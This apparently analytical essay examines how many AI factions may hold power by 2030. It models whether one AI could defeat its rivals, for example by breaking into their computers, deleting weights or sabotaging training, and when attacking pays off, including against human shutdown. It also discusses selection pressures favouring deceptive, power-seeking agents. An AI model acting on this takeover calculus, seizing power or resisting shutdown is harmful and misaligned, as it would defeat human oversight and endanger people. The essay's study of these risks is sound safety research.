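For the next year or two, company plans suggest growth in line with the upper rows of the table. Outside analysts cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, which implies about four times as much compute as a year earlier. OpenAI internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, slower than the threefold annual growth from 2023 to 2025.

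Even with a combined 80 percent share, the two companies would form a single faction only if their models shared goals. If each held 40 percent, the effective number of factions would be about 3.

### AI that speeds up its developer's research

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better models than its competitors uses them to build the next models faster. If progress doesn't become much harder, the leader's advantage grows with each round and could end in a monopoly.

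The loop concentrates power only if it helps the leader more than everyone else. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and its agents double the speed of its research while its rivals continue at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress and the rivals one, so its lead has grown from three months to fifteen. But if everyone's research doubles in speed, the rivals can reach the leader's starting point in about six weeks instead of three months.

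In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI judged that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. The loop has strengthened since. By August, OpenAI's research agents were doing far more hours of work than its people. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (November 2026), Linford reported that evaluators had found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, though showing that its lead was growing would require a comparison with its rivals' pace.

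A developer weakens the loop whenever it sells its best model, because its rivals can then use the model for their own research. Methods also reach other companies through published research and staff who change employers.

### Companies made of copies

Large companies have cost advantages, yet most companies stop growing at some point. One reason is that people are hard to coordinate. A group of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might misunderstand or mistrust each other, and a group of 100 has 4,950. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AI could remove most of this limit. If every worker is an AI that shares the chief executive's goals, nobody hides bad news to protect a career, and the company needs to do little monitoring. It could then take over a much larger part of the economy.

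Dai adds that merged monopolies can supply each other at cost instead of adding a profit margin. Looking only at efficiency, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run everything. A government that noticed this might nationalise its whole economy and put it under one AI, and other countries would have to follow or fall behind.

The argument is untested because no large company runs entirely on AI workers yet. It also depends on copies having the same goals in practice. In Cassel and colleagues' experiment, Claude rarely helped a copy of itself that was labelled as another model. A company could avoid that problem by labelling its agents correctly and giving them the same instructions, but it would still have to prevent bad habits from spreading between them, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

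AI agents that think alike may also be worse at hard problems. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives the example of stomach ulcers. An influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers settled on excess acid. The few who kept investigating bacteria turned out to be right. A company whose agents all think alike might abandon the right answer in the same way. This is a reason to use several models with different methods, though the company would still want them all to have the same goals.

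### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight models do the most to spread AI power, because anyone with enough chips can run them without the developer's permission. How much they spread power depends on how good they are compared with the best closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so measuring it on a single date can make it look unusually long or short.

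Epoch AI's estimates average over longer periods. Its *Open-weight models* also lists tests of particular skills, where the lag tends to be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lag in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Test | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
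| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills, UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (visual and spatial reasoning), Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General ability, Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |

Even with a lag of three to seven months, open models are good enough for a lot of paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, about 9 percent of the worldwide total that Exponential View had estimated a few months earlier.

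The published lags probably understate differences in power. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The same number of months also means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. In Epoch AI's May estimate, the four-month lag meant a difference in ability about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The supply of these models depends on a few companies that could change their minds. Epoch AI reported in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and Meta was reconsidering its open ones, while Baidu had moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag would roughly double to six months if the Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

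### Learning from a rival's model

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI considered three ways developers with so much less compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying published ones, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Only distillation clearly favours developers who are behind. Richer companies are better placed to invent methods because they have more chips for experiments and can pay researchers more, and everyone can copy published methods.

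In distillation, a developer sends a large number of tasks to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Around 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1 were enough to pass much of its ability on to other models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Google's API handles 100 billion tokens about every three minutes, so a provider may not be able to detect distillation from a customer's volume alone.

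Small models learn less from distillation. On a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Some reasoning skills also require a model to learn from its own trial and error. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

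In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. One American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

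If the second view is right, a crackdown would slow the Chinese developers but not stop them. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a crackdown and export controls on chips might together leave them up to nine months behind. American developers could also stop distillation of their best models by not selling access to them, but they would lose revenue.

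Distillation may increase the number of strong developers while making their models more alike. Mazeika and colleagues showed that further training can change a model's values, so a model trained on Claude's answers could pick up some of Claude's values along with its skills.

### Cheap specialised models

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that economics favours a large variety of agents. Many tasks don't need the most capable model, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models become cheaper, a specialised one may still cost slightly less. Software called a router would send each task to the most suitable agent, and the network might be able to do things that no single agent could.

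In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose routing questions among thousands of existing models. Most of them work for Martian, a company that builds model routers, so they have a commercial interest in this approach. They concede that customers tend to prefer one assistant that does everything, which keeps good specialist models from finding a market.

So far, customers have mostly moved to cheap general models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. Falling prices may keep them there by shrinking the savings from specialist models. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. If a task costs ten cents with a general model and one cent with a specialist, the specialist saves nine cents. Once both prices have fallen tenfold, it saves only 0.9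 cents, while testing and maintaining it may cost as much as before.

Tomašev and colleagues also note that the agents in such a network may be copies of one base model, which would make them easier to coordinate, so a network of a million specialists could still be a single faction.

### Governments, competition law and customers

Governments have strong reasons to want AI that a foreign company can't switch off, but the hardware is very unevenly distributed. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Grouping this compute by the country where the chips are gives an effective number of countries of at most 1.9. The United States, the European Union and China have each set aside tens of billions of dollars to build chip industries, but new factories take years. Epoch AI thinks the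 gap between American and Chinese compute is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029.

A government could get its own AI sooner by running an open-weight model on chips in its own country. It would then control the agents' instructions and could not lose access to the weights, although it would still depend on foreign developers for better versions. If Dai is right, governments would also merge the AIs within their borders. National projects might therefore add a few large factions and remove many small ones.

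Competition authorities can block mergers, but companies have found ways to avoid formal takeovers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid it $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra suggest that authorities act before such deals go through, because they can't undo a transfer of knowledge afterwards. To weaken the intelligence feedback loop, they propose that leading developers share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. This would be hard to reconcile with keeping dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

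Customers may do more than regulators to spread AI power. Korinek and Vipra feared that habit would tie users to one supplier and suggested common technical standards to make switching easier. On Vercel's gateway, most of the larger customers already move some of their work between models within a month. But a customer who uses three suppliers instead of one mostly helps the second and third largest developers, which can prevent a monopoly without creating a long tail.

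### More models, but perhaps not more factions

Suppose three developers' closed models each run on 20 percent of the world's compute, and 1,000 fine-tunes of one open-weight model share the other 40 percent equally. If fine-tuning has given each fine-tune its own goals, the effective number of factions is 8.3. If fine-tuning hasn't changed the model's goals, the fine-tunes are one faction, the largest, and the effective number is 3.6. If each pair of fine-tunes has a similarity of 0.5, it is 5.0.

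Most of the forces pushing towards a long tail add models, suppliers or users, but the AIs' goals may stay the same. Whether the goals change depends on how deeply people retrain the models they download. For example, a government that retrains a model on its own political doctrine may well change the model's goals.

### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

Published forecasts tend to cover compute, investment or the lag between models, and rarely quantify concentration. The scenarios below are illustrations, with shares of the world's operating AI compute chosen to fit different assumptions about growth.

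*One developer pulls ahead.* AI speeds up the leader's research much more than its rivals', and the leader keeps its best models private. Investors give it enough money to buy most of the new chips. A company that started with OpenAI's 11 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would have to increase its share by about 41 percent a year to reach 60 percent in five years. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the leader's must grow 3.5-fold. OpenAI has grown faster than that, but sustaining that rate for five years would be much harder.

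*A handful share the lead.* Several developers benefit from faster research, and customers keep switching between them. OpenAI and Anthropic each increase their compute about 22 percent a year faster than the world total grows, until they each have 25 percent of it and Google, Meta and SpaceX each have 10 percent.

*Compute stays spread out.* Open-weight models remain only a few months behind, so most users see no reason to pay for the best models. Governments and large companies buy their own chips, and investors stop financing faster growth at the leading developers. The five American developers keep about the same shares of compute they had at the end of 2025.

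| Scenario | Large users | Small users, 1% each | Effective number | Effective number if all small users' agents are one faction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer pulls ahead | 60 and 15% | 25 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| A handful share the lead | 25, 25, 10, 10 and 10% | 20 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Compute stays spread out | 10, 10, 8, 6 and 4% | 62 | 26.5 | 2.4 |

The second scenario fits current trends best. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry, which counts against the third scenario, and neither has pulled far ahead of the other, which counts against the first. Clear evidence that only one developer's research was speeding up would make the first scenario more likely, and a collapse in AI investment would make the third more likely.

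The last column assumes that all the small users run the same open-weight model and that an agent's weights determine which side it takes. Under these assumptions, the 62 separate users in the third scenario form one faction with 62 percent of the world's compute, slightly more than the leader's share in the first scenario. If the small users divided equally among three open-weight models with different goals, the effective number would be 6.3, almost the same as in the second scenario.

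## Whether one AI could defeat the others

All three scenarios for 2030 assume that compute changes hands gradually, through investment and sales. An AI that disabled its rivals could change the distribution of compute within days, and earlier market shares would not predict this. Estimating how many factions will exist therefore requires a separate estimate of the chance of a sudden takeover.

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the philosophers who tentatively prefer a world with many AIs, model whether one AI could defeat the others. Their model applies to AIs that plan, seek power and can improve themselves. The first such AI would have a reason to disable any later one that might get in its way, and the later one would have a reason to prepare a defence. Copies that share a goal have no reason to disable each other or defend against each other, so each AI in the model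 is best understood as a faction.

### Attack, defence and a head start

In the model, an attack is any action that permanently takes away a rival's power unless the rival has completed a defence. Four lengths of time matter:

- takeoff time, from when an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence;
- lag time, from the start of the first AI's takeoff to the start of the second's;
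- attack time, which an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack;
- defence time, which it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

The first AI prevails if it attacks before the second has finished its defence:

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack < lag + defence

Suppose that takeoff takes 30 days, preparing an attack takes 100, preparing a defence takes 50, and the second AI starts 60 days after the first. The first AI attacks on day 130, ten days before the second AI's defence is ready. If takeoff takes 300 days instead, the attack comes on day 400 and the defence is ready on day 410, so the first AI still wins by ten days. Even though defence takes half as long as attack, the second AI loses whenever its lag is longer than half the attack time.

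Bostrom argued that the course of the takeoff does matter. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another. Its AI takes nine months to start doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become a superintelligence. At that point, the second project's AI is still three months away from doing most of the work of improving itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model leaves out this kind of advantage, because in the model an attack's success depends only on whether the defence is ready.

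Takeoff time also doesn't cancel out if one AI takes longer to take off than the other. If safety training slowed the first AI's takeoff by 30 days, its effective lead would shrink by 30 days.

The simple model makes eight assumptions:

1. The first AI can only attack or pursue other goals, and the second can only defend or pursue other goals.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
3. Each knows which of them is first.
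4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack always succeeds against an unfinished defence and always fails against a finished one.
6. The AIs clash only once.
7. Neither knows what the other has decided to do.
8. They cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining.

The fifth assumption removes any role for resources. Economists who study conflict often use a formula that gives them one:

leader's chance of winning = C₁ᵐ ÷ (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

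C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of compute that the leader and its rival use in the conflict, and m is how strongly an advantage in compute affects the chance of winning. If the leader uses 60 percent of the total, it has a 60 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 84 percent chance when m is 4. Nobody knows what m would be for a conflict between AIs.

### From times to probabilities

Without exact times, an analyst can still judge which of the three is likely to be longest. The first AI is certain to prevail if either lag or defence takes longer than attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days:

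| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the first AI prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Maybe |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Maybe |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the first AI's chance of winning because it can also win in the last two cases. For example, if attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and defence takes 5, the first AI wins by a day. Nearly all of the 0.92 comes from the two rows with the longest lag, so someone who expected a lag of days would get a very different answer.

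Probability distributions give a more precise result. If the three times are independent and follow normal distributions, the chance that the first AI prevails is:

Φ((mean lag + mean defence − mean attack) ÷ √(sum of the squared standard deviations))

In one of the philosophers' examples, the mean lag is 15, the attack time is 30 and the defence time is 3, and the first AI has about a 0.3% chance of winning. If the lag is 60 and the attack time is 6, with the same defence time, the first AI is almost certain to win.

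For a less extreme case, suppose that mean lag is 120 days, defence 60 and attack 200, with standard deviations of 40, 30 and 60:

(120 + 60 − 200) ÷ √(40² + 30² + 60²) = −20 ÷ 78.1 = −0.26

The chance that one AI prevails is then about 0.40. If better methods cut the mean attack time to 100 days, the chance rises to about 0.85. A normal distribution allows negative attack times, which are impossible, but excluding them only lowers the 0.85 to 0.84.

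Speeding up attack and defence by the same proportion also helps the leader, because the lag stays the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example of the reverse, in which slowing both down helps the second AI. If attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the first AI narrowly wins, because lag plus defence takes 101. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, attack takes 150 but lag plus defence takes only 126, so the second AI survives.

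### When the AIs can choose

An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. If it maximises expected value, it attacks only when its chance of winning is greater than:

(value of not attacking − value of failing) ÷ (value of winning − value of failing)

Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the AI, leaving its rival alone is worth 60 and a failed attack is worth nothing. The AI would attack only if its chance of winning were above 0.60, so it would attack at 0.85 but not at 0.40. If a failed attack left it no worse off than not attacking, it would attack with any chance of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first AI to attack and the second to defend in most cases, unless failure carries a heavy penalty such as the loss of valuable trade.

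An AI has more reason to attack now if it fears being destroyed later. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates this effect for an AI that humans may shut down. If the AI values each period's reward 1 percent less than the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, it can expect about 50 periods' worth of reward by cooperating. A takeover that always succeeds would bring 99 periods' worth, minus whatever the AI loses by attacking, so it gains by attacking if that loss is below about 49. Saklakov leaves the case of several AIs open, but a rival that might attack later could have the same effect as the threat of shutdown.

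According to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, letting either AI attack or defend makes little difference. The second AI can win by attacking only if its attack time plus its lag is shorter than the first AI's defence time. With the times used above, the chance of this is below 0.001 when the mean attack time is 200 days and about 0.02 when it is 100 days. The second AI would also need the first not to attack while the second was preparing.

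Uncertainty about who leads matters more than uncertainty about the size of the lead. An AI that knows the gap is six months, but gives itself only a 50 percent chance of being ahead, is less likely to win by attacking than one that knows it is ahead, and more likely to need a defence.

A larger number of AIs has a similar effect. A would-be sole ruler has to divide its resources to defeat every rival, and any rival might attack it first. If it had an 85% chance of defeating each rival, independent of the other outcomes, it would have a 61% chance of defeating three rivals and a 20% chance of defeating ten. But the outcomes may not be independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed software, one method of attack might work against all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect differences between AIs to make a takeover harder.

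### Self-improvement and computer security

The first AI could use its lead to improve itself and shorten its attack time. If each improvement is as easy to find as the last, its abilities grow exponentially. If improvements become harder to find, growth slows and the rival has time to catch up.

How long each round takes also matters. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. A leader three months ahead would have time for about one such run. It could change the software around the model much faster, but there may be a limit to how much that helps without retraining.

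A simple formula connects a lead in time to a lead in strength. If both AIs follow the same path and their strength doubles at a steady rate, then:

leader's strength ÷ rival's strength = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

With a three-month lead, the leader is 1.2 times as strong if strength doubles every year, twice as strong if it doubles every three months, and eight times as strong if it doubles every month.

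Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether the intelligence feedback loop will keep speeding up research once AI does all of it, and concludes that it "could go either way". Davidson thinks the loop's first step, from better models to more research labour, has proved much stronger than expected. Research has already become about twice as fast without running short of compute for experiments, though a shortage could still slow it later. Even if research doesn't keep accelerating, full automation would make progress two to three times faster.

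Breaking into rivals' computers is probably the quickest way to turn a research lead into a takeover. An intruder could delete a rival's model weights or secretly sabotage its next training run. Gaining control through elections or accumulated wealth would usually take years, and by then a rival a few months behind would have caught up.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that computer security favours attackers when neither side invests much. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender each find one at random, and the defender fixes the one it finds. The attacker's flaw is still open 99 percent of the time. With much more investment, the advantage can shift to the defender. If the defender fixes 99 flaws and the attacker finds ten, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of having found the remaining one.

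A repair doesn't protect users until it reaches their machines, so defence time includes the delay in delivering it. Bogaart and colleagues report that in the browser test, the open-weight model worked out its attacks from repairs that the browser's makers had written but users had not yet received. Rival AIs with automatic repairs and few machines to update could be much harder targets than ordinary browser users.

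### How far apart the leaders are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra led in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Software skills may matter more for attacking a rival's computers.

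By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model at 174 points (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) converts points to time using a trend of 29 points a year on a version of the index in a METR report. At that rate, Lee's two-point gap is about three and a half weeks, and the eight points between Gemini 4 and the November leaders are about 14 weeks. The conversion is rough, and scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable. Fable 5.1, for example, scored 164 in Lee's analysis and 166 in October.

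With gaps like these in the model, the result depends heavily on which rival the leader faces. The table uses the same defence and attack times as before and a standard deviation for the lag equal to a third of its mean.

| Mean lag | Chance if attack takes 200 days | Chance if attack takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days (close rivals) | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 98 days (the October Gemini model) | 0.29 | 0.78 |
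| 120 days (the earlier example) | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 195 days (open-weight models' lag in cyber skills) | 0.72 | 0.95 |

A leader might therefore defeat the developers far behind it but not its closest rival, turning a long tail into a handful of factions. Open-weight models also have a protection that the table leaves out. Copies of their weights sit on many unconnected machines, so an attacker would struggle to destroy them all, though it could take over the large data centres that give the models most of their power.

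The true lag may also be larger or smaller than the gap between released models, because developers may be using better models privately. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, as saying that using Astra before its release raised productivity so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months. A rival watching only public scores could not have seen that advantage, though it might have had one of its own.

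### What the pretraining data show

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), does include an unreleased model. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text before any later training. The loss falls as a model gives higher probabilities to the text that actually comes next.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that its models typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose by 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it.

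This could mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but gw thinks OpenAI may just have been catching up. Its pretraining had stalled for two years, and in March 2026 it released two years of research results at once, then used spare compute for larger training runs. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes how little the loss differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

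Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, loss has improved faster since February without a matching jump in capability indices. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

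A faster pace affects the chance of a takeover most if only one developer achieves it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. But we can't measure the gap between the two companies from their figures, because the scores depend on the test data and on how text is divided into tokens.

Capability scores offer some evidence that speed-ups spread between developers. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to models that reason step by step. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by developer and finds that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. The lead changed, but neither company made the other irrelevant.

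Publishing such data could affect a conflict. Pachocki acknowledges that it shows competitors where OpenAI stands, and in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an AI that is surer of its lead is more likely to attack.

### Bargains, coalitions and mergers

War destroys things that both sides could have shared. Suppose the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning everything, but fighting would destroy a fifth of it. On average, a war would leave the leader with 48 percent of the original total and its rival with 32 percent. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gave the leader between 48 and 68 percent.

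Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AIs would reach such a deal. They draw on political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states sometimes fight anyway. Each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to lie about it, or they may not be able to trust each other to keep a deal. If the weaker AI hands over a third of its chips, the stronger AI can attack later with better odds. Large gains from continuing trade might persuade the stronger AI to keep the agreement, though.

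The weaker AIs could also unite against the leader. Any two rivals together outweigh a leader that is 1.2 times as strong as each of them, but it takes nine to outweigh one that is eight times as strong. European states formed such coalitions against Napoleon. Coalitions protect better against a leader that grows stronger over months than against an attack that takes days, because the members need time to notice the danger and agree on a plan. A coalition also reduces the number of sides in that conflict, perhaps to two, though its members may separate afterwards.

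AIs have another option that states lack. Two of them could build a joint successor with a compromise between their goals:

joint goal = w × leader's goal + (1 − w) × rival's goal

The weight w would reflect how well each AI could expect to do in a war. If both then handed their resources to the successor and shut down, neither would be left to break the agreement. Each would first have to check that the successor really had the agreed goal and that the other had kept no hidden copies. People cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from its parameters, and it is unclear whether more advanced AIs could.

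A successful merger would turn two factions into one without an attack. Two companies might still own the chips, and the agents might still have two brand names, so shares of compute and revenue would not change.

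## Whether more factions make people safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment compares a single AI that has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, or sharing humanity's values, with a large population of AIs in which about 10 percent are aligned. They prefer the population because people may survive if a "critical mass" of its AIs is aligned. They don't say how large that critical mass must be, and if it is more than about 10 percent, the single AI could be safer.

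### How many aligned factions are enough

Suppose n factions have equal power, each has a chance p of being aligned, and one faction's alignment tells us nothing about another's. Then:

chance of exactly k aligned factions = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If each of ten factions independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent, but the chance that at least three are is 7 percent. Ten factions are therefore much safer than one if a single aligned faction can protect people, but slightly more dangerous if it takes three.

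| Chance that each faction is aligned | Aligned factions needed | 1 faction | 10 factions | 100 factions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | At least one | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | At least 30% of them | 10% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | At least half of them | 60% | 83% | 98% |

As the number of factions grows, the aligned share settles near p, the chance that any one faction is aligned. A very large population is therefore safe if p is above the share people need, and unsafe if p is below it. Smaller populations are less predictable. If p is 10 percent and people need at least 30 percent of the factions on their side, they have a 27 percent chance with three factions, because one aligned faction is enough. With four factions they need two, and the chance falls to 5 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open whether adding AIs always makes people safer, and in this example it does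 not.

Unequal power can cancel the benefit of having many factions. If one faction has 60 percent of the power and nine others share the rest, friendly factions hold at least half only if the largest one is friendly, so people's safety again depends on whether a single AI is aligned.

Correlation can do the same. If all ten factions succeed or fail together, perhaps because their developers relied on the same flawed training method, ten are no better than one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that they succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance of at least one aligned faction is then 38 percent, compared with 65 percent under full independence. Different models' mistakes and stated values are similar enough to make full independence doubtful.

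The thought experiment's conclusion also depends on what people want from the future. On average, aligned AIs hold a tenth of the power in both worlds. Many factions are better only if a secure tenth is worth more to people than a one-in-ten chance of everything. That seems true if people mainly want to survive, since survival might take a tiny fraction of the world's resources. It is less clear for someone who thinks twice the resources would make the future twice as good.

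Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might need fewer aligned AIs if they could join a coalition, as small states do. Two evenly matched AIs might both want human help, since even a small contribution could decide the outcome. But people would need something to offer, and they may have little once AIs do most of the work and fighting.

### More than one attempt

So far p has been fixed, but people might raise it with practice. If the first powerful AI defeats all its rivals, its developer has to get its values right the first time. If a population of AIs lasts, people can study the first AI's failures before they build the fifth. Suppose the first has a 90 percent chance of being misaligned, and that risk falls by a fifth with each new generation. The chance of alignment then rises from 10 percent in the first generation to 63 percent in the fifth.

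Experience with language models somewhat supports this argument. Hardly anyone predicted them, and researchers found ways to make them behave fairly well only after years of trial and error. But those early failures did little harm and were mostly easy to see. If a powerful AI hides its goals, its developer learns nothing from it, and an early generation of AIs that keeps most of the power may not let a better one replace it.

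Similar AIs could hide a failure without meaning to. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when all the agents checking a piece of work make the same mistake, a human supervisor sees several confident checkers in agreement. People learn more from a population whose members fail in different ways, because disagreement between them can reveal a mistake.

### Competition that wears away good values

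Competition could also lower p. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. For example, one company may tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

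A small advantage in growth rate is enough to change the makeup of the population quickly if generations are short. Suppose 90 percent of agents start out aligned, but the others multiply 5 percent faster in each generation. The two groups are equal in size after about 45 generations. With a new generation every month, that takes less than four years.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who co-wrote a reply to Hendrycks with Simon Friederich, objects that the danger depends on how AIs evolve. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he agrees that blind natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. But developers choose which models to train, and customers choose which to use. An article at Human Progress therefore compares AI evolution to the domestication of animals, in which breeders decide which individuals reproduce. Breeders are unlikely to choose a dog that bites its owner, however well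 it would do in the wild.

This is a good reply as long as people do the choosing and can see what they are choosing. A customer can easily notice that an agent is rude or slow, but may never learn that it broke a rule to finish on time. The comparison with domestication also weakens as AIs take over designing their successors.

Competition might harm people even if nobody builds an AI with bad intentions. In one story from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), companies use AI to automate their managers, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow, while selling people plenty of cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually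 use up resources such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The ending stays the same when Critch changes the details, such as having engineers lose their jobs before managers, or having banks automate to keep up with the companies. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI may likewise fail to change where the economy is going, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

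One objection is that an aligned company could automate as fully as its rivals, trade as quickly, and still spend its profits on what its human shareholders want. This applies an idea Christiano (2019) describes in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, a similarly sized group of humans has one that works about as well. If so, aligned factions should roughly keep the share of power they start with.

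In a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an arms race as one of two ways competition could still ruin the future. An arms race leaves every side worse off than if all had held back, so all have a reason to negotiate. Better technology for making binding promises might solve this problem, and five factions would probably reach agreement more easily than five million.

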